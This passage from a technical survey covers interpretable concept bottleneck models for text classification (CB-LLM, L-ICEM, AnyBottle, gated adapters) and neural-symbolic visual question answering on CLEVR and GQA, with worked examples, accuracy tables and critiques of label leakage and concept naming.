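C3M needs some human concept labels to start from, and most large datasets have none. CT-CBM, the method of Bhan and colleagues, gets its labels from a small language model instead. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, use an even cheaper source, the kind of embedding similarity that StructCBM relies on. Their classifier, CB-LLM, takes five steps to build:

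1. ChatGPT writes a list of concepts for each class, with one request per class.
2. The embedding model E turns every training text x and every concept into a vector. The score of concept j on the text is the dot product E(concept j) · E(x), which is high when the two are close in meaning.
3. The program corrects the scores with the help of the text's true class.
4. A language model with a concept layer on top learns to reproduce the corrected scores from the text. The training maximises a version of cosine similarity that cubes the scores first, so the highest ones count most.
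5. The program sets negative concept values to zero and fits a weighted sum for each class.

Sun and colleagues drop the negative values because their meaning is unclear. A value of −0.4 for "delicious food" could mean that the food was bad or that the review doesn't mention it. In the last step, the program minimises

(classification error) + 0.0007 × (0.99 × sum of |w| + 0.005 × sum of w²)

where w runs over the weights. The penalty on absolute size pushes many weights to exactly zero, so that a person has fewer terms to read for each class. The contribution of a concept to a class is its weight times its value, and the explanation of a prediction lists the largest contributions.

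Scoring concepts with the embedding model is much faster than labelling them with a large language model. DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, has 560,000 training texts, and Sun and colleagues use 476 concepts for it. Labelling every text for every concept with a large language model would take more than 266 million calls, at one call per judgement. The embedding model scored a dataset of this size in about 1.6 hours, whereas Llama 3, an open model from Meta, took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts per dataset. Neither the embedding model nor ChatGPT is needed after training.

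The correction in the third step needs a closer look, because it removes most of the accuracy gap to the end-to-end model. It keeps a score only if the score is positive and ChatGPT wrote the concept for the text's own class. All other scores become zero. The following scores are made up, for a news story about a chipmaker's profits and its new processor that carries the label "Business":

| Concept | Written for the class | Score before | Score after |
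|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly earnings | Business | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Merger talks | Business | −0.05 | 0 |
| New computer hardware | Sci/Tech | 0.48 | 0 |
| Match results | Sports | −0.10 | 0 |

The story describes new computer hardware, but the corrected score marks that concept as absent. Mixed reviews have the same problem. If a favourable restaurant review complains about a rude waiter, the correction sets "rude staff" to zero because ChatGPT wrote that concept for negative reviews. Sometimes the correction fixes a real error. Embeddings confuse "the acting is far from good" with praise for the acting, and in a negative review the correction removes the false praise. But the correction uses only the class, so it can't distinguish false scores from correct ones.

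Training the concept layer to match the corrected scores also requires it to learn the class. Only the correct class's concepts have scores above zero, so these training targets leak the label even without the concept names.

The accuracies below are for CB-LLM on RoBERTa-base, a language model of the same type as BERT. The end-to-end model is RoBERTa-base after ordinary fine-tuning. The fifth column is for a model that Sun and colleagues built to imitate TBM and C3M together, using concept labels from Llama 3 on 1,000 texts per dataset.

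| Dataset | Concepts | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction | Imitation of TBM and C3M | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (positive or negative) | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

With the correction, the accuracy gap is about half a point on SST-2 and AG News and slightly negative on the other two datasets. Without it, the gap is between 4.5 and 5 points on three datasets and about 1 point on DBpedia. The correction adds 3.6 points of accuracy on average. The uncorrected results better show what the named concepts can do, because the scores behind them depend only on the text and the wording of the concept.

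Sun and colleagues write that even the uncorrected version significantly outperforms the imitation of TBM and C3M. In their own figures, however, the imitation does better on three of the four datasets, even though it had concept labels for only 1,000 texts. It seems that a modest number of judgements from a language model can be more useful than similarity scores for hundreds of thousands of texts.

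*Gated Concept Adapters* reports the same 94.5% for a rerun of CB-LLM on AG News, so the accuracy figure looks reliable. The rerun also measured how closely each concept is tied to a single class. CB-LLM scored 0.82, and the other four concept models in the comparison scored 0.51 or lower. CB-LLM's high score is to be expected, because the training targets for its concept layer were sorted by class.

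Sun and colleagues also showed workers the name of a concept with the texts that activated it most strongly, and asked them to rate the match from 1 to 5. The reported average rating was 1.5 times that of earlier methods. These ratings support the concept names for texts with strong activations, but they don't test cases where the activation is zero, as it would be for the missing complaint about the waiter.

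### A vector for each concept

A short list of concept scores, with one number per concept, can't hold much information. "Service: bad" describes both a slow waiter and one who throws a plate, though a person would rate the two meals very differently. Earlier work on images replaced each concept's number with a vector, which can represent such differences, and passed all the vectors to the label predictor. Accuracy improved, but the entries of each vector have no names, so people could no longer follow how the predictor got from the concepts to the label.

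De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, try to keep both advantages. Their model, L-ICEM (also written LICEM), computes a vector vⱼ and an ordinary score cⱼ between 0 and 1 for each concept. The scores go into a weighted sum, and the vectors set the weights:

score for class i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ + bᵢ

wᵢⱼ = ρᵢ(vⱼ)

bᵢ = βᵢ(v₁, v₂, …)

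Here ρ and β are small neural networks. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the bias b is the equation's value when every concept score is zero. CB-LLM and TBM use the same weights for all texts, while L-ICEM produces a new equation for each text, which a user can read like any other weighted sum.

Weights that change with the text can be useful. In the restaurant example worked out by hand, the sum lost a star when a review didn't mention the service, and a bias that depends on the text could restore that star.

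The example of the two waiters shows the drawback. Suppose "good food" is 1 and "good service" is 0 for both reviews. L-ICEM might give food a weight of 0.9 for the class "good restaurant" in the first review and 0.3 in the second. With a bias of 0, the class scores are then 0.9 and 0.3, even though the concept scores are identical. The second equation shows that the food counted for little, but no concept explains why. The explanation is in the vectors, which the model computes from the whole text. L-ICEM is therefore a concept bottleneck only if the vectors count as concept values, and vectors can leak much more information than single scores.

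De Santis and colleagues also describe a version, R-ICEM, that replaces the sum with a logical rule for each text, such as "good food and good service mean a good restaurant". The score is the lowest value among the concepts in the rule, so 0.9 for good food and 0.3 for good service give the restaurant 0.3. As with the sum, networks that take the vectors as input determine which concepts enter the rule.

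The text encoder is Mixtral 8x7B, a large open language model from the French company Mistral AI. De Santis and colleagues don't fine-tune it. They prompt it to sum up the text in one word and use the internal vector it produces at that point to represent the text. They compare three sources of concept labels:

- In supervised training, the labels come from human annotations.
- In generative training, a language model labels the training texts, and the concept layer learns from its labels.
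- In self-supervised training, the concept layer doesn't learn to score the concepts at all. Mixtral answers questions about them for every text, including new ones.

Self-supervised training removes the need for annotations, but it requires the prompting that a trained concept layer was supposed to avoid. Mixtral has to run anyway to encode the text, so no outside model is involved, but a user who chose this design to save computing would gain little over TBM. The concept scores are good, and on some datasets they match the human annotations better than the scores from concept models trained on all the annotations.

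Three of the datasets have human concept labels: a collection of drug reviews, CEBaB, and the Italian dataset MultiEmotions-IT. For a fourth, on depression, Mixtral generated six concepts, including hopelessness, fatigue and sleep disturbances. De Santis and colleagues report that their models perform about as well as an end-to-end model and that the end-to-end model never came first. That model consisted of a few layers on top of the same Mixtral vectors, so the comparison isolates the effect of the concepts, but it is less demanding than a comparison with a fully fine-tuned model of Mixtral's size.

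### Concepts selected from a sparse autoencoder

All the methods so far start from a list of named concepts, but *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from unnamed features learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a model's internal state as a few active features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the state from them. It is trained without labels, yet many of its features respond to a pattern that people can recognise, such as a topic or a turn of phrase.

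For their main text experiments, Stammer and colleagues use Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, and an autoencoder with a dictionary of 64,512 features. They keep Gemma frozen and train a small neural network to classify the texts from Gemma's internal states. This end-to-end classifier, which they call the teacher, guides the choice of concepts. They also fine-tune the autoencoder so that the teacher gives similar outputs for Gemma's original states and the autoencoder's reconstructions of them.

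The concept list grows by one feature per round:

1. The program fits the current concepts to the teacher's outputs by least squares. The part they fail to explain is the residual R.
2. It takes the texts with the largest residuals, 800 of them for AG News.
3. In each of these texts it looks for words that the teacher relied on and the current concepts missed. Features that are active on those words become candidates.
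4. It adds the candidate that best matches the residual and retrains the label predictor.

For the last choice, let aⱼ be the list of feature j's activations on all the texts. The score of the feature is

sⱼ = ‖aⱼᵀR‖ / ‖aⱼ‖

Suppose three texts have residuals of 2, −1 and 0 for one class. A feature that is active only on the first text, with strength 1, scores 2. A feature with strength 1 on all three texts scores 1/√3, or about 0.58. The program picks the first feature because it is active only where the explanation is missing. The rounds end when accuracy stops improving or no useful candidate is left. The loop resembles TBM's, except that AnyBottle can choose only features in its dictionary.

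After the selection, the program trains the final label predictor on both the full list of concepts and shortened versions, keeping the concepts in the order they were discovered. This is meant to let the model stop after the first few concepts on an easy text, once it is confident enough. The method works well on images, but on AG News the model needs 63 of its roughly 94 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy, and one more takes it to 95%. The jump at 64 concepts is probably an artefact of the training, which used shortened lists of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 concepts.

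Stammer and colleagues tested AnyBottle on AG News and on PubMed-20k, where the task is to classify sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusion. They also tried another, weaker teacher, a smaller Gemma model prompted to name the class. The figures are averages of three runs, and the accuracy weights each class equally.

| Dataset and teacher | Concepts | Accuracy | Difference from teacher (points) | Fit of the names |
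|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained teacher | 94 | 90.4% | −0.2 | 0.469 |
| PubMed-20k, trained teacher | 100 | 76.0% | 0.0 | 0.526 |
| AG News, prompted teacher | 30 | 70.5% | +0.8 | 0.094 |
| PubMed-20k, prompted teacher | 23 | 43.8% | +15.9 | 0.146 |

With the trained teachers, the accuracy gap is practically zero. A classifier that uses the whole dictionary, of which 31,477 features are active on AG News, also reaches 90.4%. Cutting the list to fewer than a hundred features therefore loses no accuracy, and it makes the list short enough for a person to go through.

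The last column shows how much a person would learn by doing so. For each concept, a language model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a one-sentence description. Given only that description, the same model predicts how strongly the concept responds to 20 other texts. The fit is the correlation between the predictions and the actual activations. A correlation of 0.469 means the descriptions account for about 22% of the variation. The test is also fairly easy, because half of the 20 texts activate the concept strongly and the other half weakly or not at all.

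On AG News, the bottleneck almost matches the teacher's accuracy, but the names capture only a small part of what the concepts respond to. Accuracy and the quality of the names are independent. With the prompted teacher, AnyBottle was slightly more accurate than the teacher on AG News, although its descriptions were close to useless. A small accuracy gap shows that the selected features contain the information the teacher used, but not whether anyone can describe those features.

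The gap would also be larger against a stronger baseline. On AG News, the teacher reaches about 90.5%, while the much smaller RoBERTa-base reaches about 95% after ordinary fine-tuning. AnyBottle scores 4 to 5 points lower than RoBERTa-base, mostly because it leaves Gemma frozen by design. The concepts account for hardly any of the difference.

### Concepts learned in every layer

*Gated Concept Adapters* trains the unnamed dimensions directly on the classification task. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and all the designs described so far take their concepts from a single point in that series. The gated adapters sit at several layers (all 12 in RoBERTa-base). Each adapter turns the vector of every word or word fragment into 56 numbers, so the model has 12 × 56 = 672 concept dimensions.

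A gate between 0 and 1 multiplies each number, so that the model can switch a dimension off for one word and leave it on for another:

concept value = gate × raw value

The model then combines the words in each layer into one summary s of 56 numbers. For each label k, it takes a weighted average of the 12 summaries and computes

score for label k = wₖ · (Σₗ aₖₗsₗ) + bₖ

where aₖₗ is the attention that label k pays to layer l, and the model computes it from the same summaries. The label predictor receives nothing else. Inside RoBERTa the text still passes from layer to layer in the ordinary way, so the concepts limit what reaches the decision without limiting what the language model computes beforehand.

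Training on classification error alone would leave the dimensions diffuse and repetitive, so training also penalizes large values, gates that stay open, dimensions that duplicate each other, and decisions spread thinly over many dimensions. On AG News, the average correlation between dimensions is 0.20 with the penalties and 0.45 without them. Accuracy is slightly higher with the penalties, at 94.4% compared with 94.1%.

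AG News allows a comparison of the trained-in methods:

| Method | Backbone | Concepts | Accuracy | End-to-end, same backbone | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | RoBERTa-base | 216 | 90.1% | 95.1% | 5.0 |
| CB-LLM with correction | RoBERTa-base | 216 | 94.5% | 95.1% | 0.6 |
| Gated adapters, trained with the encoder | RoBERTa-base | 672 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 0.4 |
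| Gated adapters on a fine-tuned encoder | RoBERTa-base | 672 | 95.1% | 94.8% | −0.2 |
| AnyBottle | Gemma-2-2B, frozen | 94 | 90.4% | 90.5% | 0.2 |

Only one method in the table has a large gap, and it is also the only one that gets its concept values from named descriptions without using the class labels. The others either adjust the concept scores to the class or learn the dimensions from the classification task.

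In the fourth row, the adapters are attached to a frozen RoBERTa model already trained on the task. The upper layers of such a model largely encode the answer, and the adapters rely mostly on those layers. The high accuracy is therefore little evidence of the concepts' quality. It does show that a developer can add a readable last step to a finished classifier with almost no loss of accuracy on this dataset.

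The adapters reduce performance more when the labels draw finer distinctions. In the full version of GoEmotions, each comment can have any of 28 labels. Performance is measured by macro-F1, which balances missed labels against false alarms and gives every label equal weight. RoBERTa scores 52.3%, compared with 45.9% when the adapters are trained together with it and 50.9% when they are trained on the fine-tuned encoder. Most of the loss is on rare emotions. Scores for the eight emotions with fewer than 100 test examples drop by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 2.9 points for the two most frequent labels. On a dataset of toxic online comments, using the newer ModernBERT encoder and 40 dimensions per layer, the F1 score for the main label falls only from 71.6% to 70.8%.

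The model uses these dimensions. Zeroing the ten that most support an emotion lowers that emotion's predicted probability by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.001 for ten random ones.

### What is lost when the name comes last

The gated dimensions get their names after training. A program collects the phrases and examples that activate a dimension most strongly and those that push it in the opposite direction. Two language models each propose a name, and a third decides on the final one. *Gated Concept Adapters* reports a check of 100 names for each of three datasets. An automated auditor, with no human reviewers, compared the names with the collected phrases and accepted 65% under the strict standard.

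If the concepts behind a typical decision are no better than average, three or four of the top ten would carry a name that their own evidence doesn't fully support. The rejected names went wrong in several ways:

| Name given | What the evidence contained |
|---|---|
| Politics | "Points", "knee", "Manning", "Champions League" and "Manchester United" |
| Oil | Oil prices, but also welfare protests, power shortages and an airport collapse |
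| Cake Day Celebration | "Happy cake day", but also "wish", "heart" and "home" |
| Negative Moral Character / thank | Several short expressions of thanks |

A better naming program would replace "Politics" with something about sport. The name "Oil" is harder to fix, because the dimension behind it may not correspond to any property that has a short name. Training did not require it to. The penalties encourage dimensions that are compact and distinct from each other, and a mixture of oil prices and power shortages can be both.

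Whether a concept is named before or after it is learned also affects what counts as a mistake. TBM starts with a question, such as whether the reviewer liked the food, so anyone can answer it from the text and compare the answer with GPT-4's. If the two differ on a clear case, the concept value is wrong. A dimension that is learned first and named later has no such question. When "Politics" is high for a football report, either the name or the value may be wrong, and no fact about the report can determine which. Concept accuracy, which Koh and colleagues could measure for every wing colour, is therefore undefined for such a dimension. The nearest substitute is to measure how well the name fits the dimension, but this doesn't check the value. It is also unclear how a person should correct the value, because the right number depends on what the dimension stands for.

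The gated dimensions are also harder to interpret because their values can be positive or negative, and either sign can support a label. One dimension in the emotion model was named "Rock Beats", after the game of rock, paper, scissors, but the game appeared mainly among phrases at the negative end. The positive end responded to words of welcome, agreement and congratulation. CB-LLM avoids this confusion by dropping negative values.

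With AnyBottle, developers also give up control over what is on the list. A hospital that wants decisions to be based partly on blood pressure can add it to a list of questions like ClinStructor's. AnyBottle will use it only if the dictionary contains a suitable feature and the selection picks it. But the hospital doesn't have to guess in advance what matters, and the list may include cues that no expert would have thought of.

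Stammer and colleagues argue that a short list makes the problem manageable, because people can check a few dozen names by hand but not thousands. They recommend doing this check before using such a model for important decisions. A reviewer can reject a bad name, but can't fix a dimension that mixes concepts by checking it. They also point out that AnyBottle copies its teacher's shortcuts, because it selects features for agreement with the teacher, not for whether they are sound reasons. In TBM's list for SNLI, names like "Hypothesis Truthfulness" pointed to a probable bias. AnyBottle's features are named after they are selected, so people can spot a shortcut this way only if the name happens to describe it.

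## Visual question answering over a fixed list of objects, attributes and relations

The oldest systems that answer questions about an image through named concepts turn the image into a table. Each row describes one object, and the columns give its shape, colour, position and so on. Another part of the system translates the question into a program, a short list of operations such as "keep only the cubes" or "read off the colour". Running the program on the table produces the answer.

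Researchers usually call these systems neural-symbolic, because neural networks fill in the table and explicit logical steps then derive the answer from it. The two main early examples, from 2018 and 2019, predate the term "concept bottleneck", and later work has generally kept the older name. Some of these systems still meet the definition of a concept bottleneck, while others have a table and a program but also let information from the image affect the answer without passing through the table.

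### One question, step by step

The CLEVR dataset (2017) contains computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each object has one of eight colours, is made of metal or rubber, and is either large or small. The questions are also computer-generated, from 90 templates, so each one comes with the exact list of operations that answers it.

Here is the table for an invented scene with five objects. The last column gives each object's position from left (0) to right (10).

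| Object | Shape | Colour | Material | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cube | Green | Metal | Large | 6 |
| 2 | Cylinder | Red | Rubber | Small | 2 |
| 3 | Sphere | Blue | Metal | Small | 4 |
| 4 | Cylinder | Yellow | Rubber | Large | 8 |
| 5 | Cube | Grey | Rubber | Large | 3 |

The question is "What colour is the cylinder to the left of the metal cube?" Its program has eight steps:

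| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the whole scene | Objects 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | Keep the metal objects | Objects 1, 3 |
| 3 | Keep the cubes | Object 1 |
| 4 | Pass on the only object left | Object 1 |
| 5 | Find everything to the left of it | Objects 2, 3, 5 |
| 6 | Keep the cylinders | Object 2 |
| 7 | Pass on the only object left | Object 2 |
| 8 | Read off the colour | Red |

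If the table wrongly lists object 2 as purple, the program answers "purple", and correcting that entry corrects the answer. Listing the metal cube as rubber is a more serious mistake, because step 3 then leaves no objects to pass on.

### NS-VQA

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, built a system of this kind with three parts. The scene parser outlines each object, classifies its shape, colour, material and size, and estimates its position. They trained it on 4,000 generated images with complete annotations. The question parser is a network that translates the question's sequence of words into a program, which is a sequence of operations. The executor is ordinary Python code with one function for each operation.

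The question parser first learns from 270 example programs, three for each template. It then trains on questions that have answers but no programs. For each one, the parser writes a program, the executor runs it, and the parser gets a reward if the answer is right. Accuracy falls from 99.8% with 270 example programs to 89.5% with 180 and 74.4% with 90.

NS-VQA's accuracy of 99.8% is 0.9 points higher than that of MAC (98.9%), the best end-to-end model in the comparison that learned without any programs. People scored 92.6%. Unlike MAC, NS-VQA had annotated objects and example programs to learn from.

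NS-VQA also usually writes the correct program. With 500 annotated programs, it recovered 88% of the true programs, and with 9,000 it recovered almost all of them. An earlier system, IEP, also writes a program, but runs it with neural networks that work on image features. Yi and colleagues found that IEP often produced a long, wrong program that still led to the correct answer. IEP's networks can learn to compensate for a bad program, which NS-VQA's executor can't do.

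In the notation y = f(g(x)), the scene parser is g, and the question parser and executor together make up f. The image can affect the answer only through the table, so NS-VQA meets the definition of a concept bottleneck. Unlike in the model of Koh and colleagues, the number of concept values varies with the number of objects, and f also receives the question. When an operation receives the wrong kind of input from the previous one, the executor picks a random answer from those the final step could give, so the table doesn't explain the answer.

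Two further tests show what the 99.8% accuracy depends on. In the first, the training images contained only grey, blue, brown and yellow cubes and only red, green, purple and cyan cylinders. On test images with the colours swapped, accuracy dropped to 63.9%, below the 68.7% to 78.8% of the four other models in the comparison. The scene parser had learned to infer an object's shape from its colour, so it could list a red cube as a cylinder, and the program then ran correctly on the wrong entry. Yi and colleagues fixed this by training a separate network to recognise shapes in greyscale images, which raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4% without changes to the question parser or the executor.

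The second test uses questions that people wrote about CLEVR images. NS-VQA answered at most 67.8% of these correctly. Most of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the question parser, which can't translate some of the ways people phrase questions into its fixed set of operations. The scene parser is a less likely cause because the images are of the same kind as before.

### Learning concepts from questions and answers

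NS-VQA needs shape and colour labels for every training object. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced NS-CL, which learns what words such as "red" and "cube" mean from images, questions and answers. It needs no attribute labels or example programs, but its object detector learned from 4,000 images with marked object positions.

For each detected object, NS-CL computes a vector. One small network turns this into a vector for the object's shape, another into a vector for its colour, and so on. Every concept also has a vector, and the system compares the two:

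P(object is a cube) = σ((similarity − γ) / τ)

The similarity is the cosine between the object's shape vector and the vector for "cube", γ and τ are constants, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2 and τ at 0.1 (made-up values), a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.27.

The program then works with probabilities instead of yes-or-no entries. Suppose that in the invented scene, glare on the metal cube makes the system only 45% sure that it is metal. A table with hard values would list it as rubber, and the program would fail. NS-CL keeps all five objects and gives each one the lower of its two probabilities:

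| Object | P(metal) | P(cube) | P(metal cube) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (green metal cube) | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 2 (red rubber cylinder) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 (blue metal sphere) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 (yellow rubber cylinder) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 (grey rubber cube) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Object 1 still comes first. Soft values also make the training possible, because the error in a wrong final answer can be traced back through the operations to the vectors that caused it, which are then adjusted slightly to improve them. The question parser learns by reward, as in NS-VQA.

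At the start, the system has learned neither the words nor the programs, so Mao and colleagues first train it on short questions about scenes with at most three objects, such as "What is the shape of the red object?" They then add questions about spatial relations, followed by longer questions, and describe this order as essential.

NS-CL scores 98.9% on CLEVR after training on 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the usual number. MAC reaches 67.3% with a tenth of the usual number. In one test, NS-CL trained on scenes with fewer than six objects and on simpler questions, and still scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of any size.

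NS-CL takes its concept names from the words in the questions, whereas the gated adapters for text get theirs after training. Anyone can therefore check whether an object's value for "red" is correct. Mao and colleagues checked the values against CLEVR's annotations and found that about 99% of those for colour, material, shape and size were correct. The values for spatial relations were less accurate because no CLEVR question asks about a relation directly.

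NS-CL fits the definition of a concept bottleneck less closely than NS-VQA does. Its concept values are soft, and it computes them while the program runs, from vectors that contain more than the named properties.

### From simple solids to photographs

Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues count 19 concepts in CLEVR, all about equally common, whereas photographs contain thousands, most of them rare. The standard test for photographs is GQA, which Hudson and Manning released in 2019. It has 22 million questions about more than 110,000 images. Each training image has a scene graph, which lists objects and attributes as the CLEVR table does and adds named relations, such as a boy holding a toothbrush. Hudson and Manning generated the questions from these graphs and provided programs with them.

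A strict program is fragile when the table contains many errors. If an answer depends on five entries with independent errors, and each entry is right 99.9% of the time, all five are right 99.5% of the time. If each entry is right 80% of the time, all five are right only 33% of the time. *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning* (2020) reports that NS-VQA did poorly on GQA, even with a new scene parser trained for photographs, because wrong or incomplete scene graphs made its fixed operations fail.

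NS-CL's soft values have limited benefit. Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Concepts and Operations*, adapted NS-CL to GQA and measured 47.0% accuracy, even when it was given the true programs. A model that receives only the question scores 41.1% on GQA's test set, so NS-CL's table of concepts seems to have added little. Later systems that run programs with general-purpose vision models, without training on GQA, have scored about the same. *VSA4VQA* (2024) reports 46.5% for its own method and 47.3% for the best earlier one.

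Li and colleagues then improved the executor. Their detector scores each object on 1,313 object classes and 622 attributes, giving 1,935 concept values per object. The detector is weak, with a mean average precision of 24.9 out of 100, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Even for objects it detects correctly, the true attribute ranks 17th out of 622 on average.

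Li and colleagues made two changes to compensate. The first lets the system learn a separate vector length for each concept in each type of operation, whereas NS-CL scales all concept vectors to the same length before comparing them with an object. Common concepts such as "white" end up with longer vectors than rare ones such as "pink", and therefore with higher scores. Favoring common concepts makes sense when the detector is unsure, but it also means that part of the improvement probably comes from learning which answers are common in GQA rather than from better recognizing what is in the photograph.

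The second change gives each operation a weight. The original system answered "yes" when asked "Is there a bag in this image that is not black?" about a photograph of a black bag. The operation that looks for bags produced such high values that they outweighed those from the operation that excludes black objects. Doubling the output of the excluding operation corrected the answer. In the full system, a small network takes the program as input and sets the weights.

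Weighting the operations raised accuracy from 47.0% to 51.3%. Letting the vectors differ in length brought it to 54.7%, and learning a length for each type of operation brought it to 56.1%.

When Li and colleagues gave the same executor ordinary image features instead of the readable table of 1,935 named scores, accuracy fell to 53.0%, so using the table does not obviously reduce accuracy here. But the table explains less than it seems to, because an operation named after one concept can draw on any of the others. To decide whether an object is a "spectator", for example, the executor passes all 1,935 scores through a small network.

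### A program that steers an end-to-end model

Tang and Ma (2020), in *Interpretable Neural Computation for Real-World Compositional Visual Question Answering*, also generate a scene graph and a program, but they use LXMERT, an end-to-end model trained on large collections of images and text, to produce the answer. LXMERT first receives the question and the features of all the regions in the image. The program then runs on the scene graph and selects regions in steps, for example all birds, then the bird on the left, then the furniture to the right of that bird. LXMERT processes the regions selected at each step and answers after the last step.

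This is not a concept bottleneck, because LXMERT receives image information that bypasses the named concepts. It starts with the whole image, and it receives even the selected regions as lists of 2,048 unnamed numbers. The scene graph affects only which regions LXMERT processes in the later steps.

The table gives accuracy on GQA's test set. Binary questions have answers such as yes or no, and open questions allow any answer.

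| System | How it answers | All questions | Binary | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Without the image | 41.1% | 61.9% | 22.7% |
| Li and colleagues | From concept scores | 56.4% | 74.8% | 40.1% |
| Tang and Ma | LXMERT with selected regions | 58.5% | 75.6% | 41.1% |
| LXMERT | End-to-end | 60.3% | 77.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural State Machine | End-to-end, with a graph of the image | 63.2% | 78.9% | 49.3% |

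Li and colleagues' system is 4.0 points less accurate than LXMERT and 6.8 points less accurate than the Neural State Machine, the best model in their comparison. The gap is larger on open questions, which have many possible answers. Tang and Ma's system trails LXMERT by only 1.8 points, but that loss comes from adding the selection steps rather than from imposing a bottleneck. LXMERT and the Neural State Machine are both end-to-end models from 2019, so the gap to a current model trained on GQA would probably be larger.

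Tang and Ma argue that their system understands questions better than LXMERT, because its answers are more plausible. GQA's plausibility score measures whether an answer makes sense for the question, and their system scores 87.9 against LXMERT's 84.5. But the model that never receives the image scores 87.3, so plausible answers are weak evidence that a system has understood the image.

### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

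GQA has human-made scene graphs, so researchers can replace g's output with the true concept values and count the remaining errors. These experiments use the training or validation images because GQA's other test sets have no public scene graphs. The two columns below may cover different questions, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method that computes the answer | From the photograph | From the true scene graph |
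|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, true programs | 56.1% | 89.6% |
| Tang and Ma's strict executor, true programs | not measured | 97.7% |
| Tang and Ma's strict executor, generated programs | not measured | 91.5% |
| Flan-T5-XXL, a language model | 56.8% | 78.7% |

In Li and colleagues' tests, perfect perception raises the system's accuracy by more than 33 points, to the level of people, who score 89.3%. Errors in translating the question into a program have a much smaller effect. Using generated programs instead of true ones lowers accuracy from photographs from 56.1% to 54.1%. Li and colleagues' parser gets 91.2% of programs exactly right, compared with 85.1% for an older parser, but the final accuracies differ by only 0.1 points.

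Question parsing matters more when perception is perfect. In Tang and Ma's experiment, parsing errors lower accuracy by more than 6 points. A misread question makes no difference if the table would have led to a wrong answer anyway, so the small effect of parsing errors in the first experiment is partly due to the poor detector.

Tang and Ma blame incomplete and ambiguous annotations for the last 2.3 points. Their strict executor scores about 8 points higher on true scene graphs than the soft executor of Li and colleagues, although the test sets may differ. This would make sense, because averaging over uncertain objects helps when the scene graph is unreliable but can only make the result less precise when it is correct.

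The last row comes from *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (2024), which compares two models that share a language model and have not been trained on GQA. One receives the photograph through a vision component, and the other receives the true scene graph as text. Accuracy is 22 points higher with the scene graph, so perception is the larger problem here too. But even with the scene graph, the language model gets 21% of the answers wrong, far more than a strict program does.

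A system can also fail to find an answer that is in the graph. *Scene Graph Reasoning for Visual Question Answering* (2020) describes a system that moves from object to object along the relations in the graph until it reaches an answer. With automatically generated graphs, it correctly answered 53.2% of the open questions whose answer was in the graph. The errors could come from mistakes elsewhere in the graph or from following a wrong path.

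GQA may also make reasoning look easier than it is. In "What is the little boy doing?", the word "little" makes no difference if the photograph shows only one boy. Li and colleagues removed every attribute and relation that a program could run without. This changed 59% of the questions but lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. Most GQA questions therefore need fewer steps than their programs contain.

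GQA's questions came from its scene graphs, so the graphs nearly always contain what is needed to answer them. High scores on the true scene graphs therefore don't show that a fixed list of concepts covers every question people might ask. For example, a person could ask whether a boy in the image looks tired, which the list may not cover.

### Keeping only part of the graph

Scene graphs can have dozens of objects, and a user who wants to check an answer needs to know which ones mattered. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (Tilli and Vu, 2024) trains a network to pick a fixed number of objects for each question. The network scores every object by how well it matches the question and keeps those with the highest scores. A second network computes the answer from only the selected part of the graph.

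Choosing objects is a yes-or-no decision, so small changes to the scores usually don't alter the selection, and ordinary training has no error signal to learn from. Tilli and Vu compare four ways of approximating this signal, and accuracy depends heavily on which one is used. The best, AIMLE, averaged 93.3% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for the same system without selection. The results varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, so selection neither clearly helped nor hurt. The other three methods averaged 91.1%, 81.1% and 30.6%.

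Tilli and Vu also asked 60 people to compare, two at a time, the selections from the three better methods. AIMLE's selections won 226 comparisons, lost 155 and tied 339. People preferred methods whose selections more often contained the words of the question and the answer. With only three methods, this agreement could easily be a coincidence.

All of these results use GQA's true scene graphs as input, so they can't be compared with accuracies from photographs. The system also has no concept predictor, because human annotators supplied the concepts. It adds a second restriction inside f, which shortens the explanation, but the network that combines the selected objects is still opaque, unlike a program.

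### Rules that a language model writes

In a program-based system, a developer has to write the code for each operation and extend it when users ask a new kind of question. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, use a large language model to write these extensions. Their executor uses answer-set programming, in which a developer writes logical rules and a solver applies them to derive conclusions from facts. It represents the scene graph and the program as facts, such as "object 1 is a baseball player", and defines the operations for GQA in about 60 rules.

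When the rules fail to answer an example correctly, the language model proposes new ones. The solver tests each proposal in three ways:

1. It checks that the rule is valid code. If not, the language model gets the error message and tries again.
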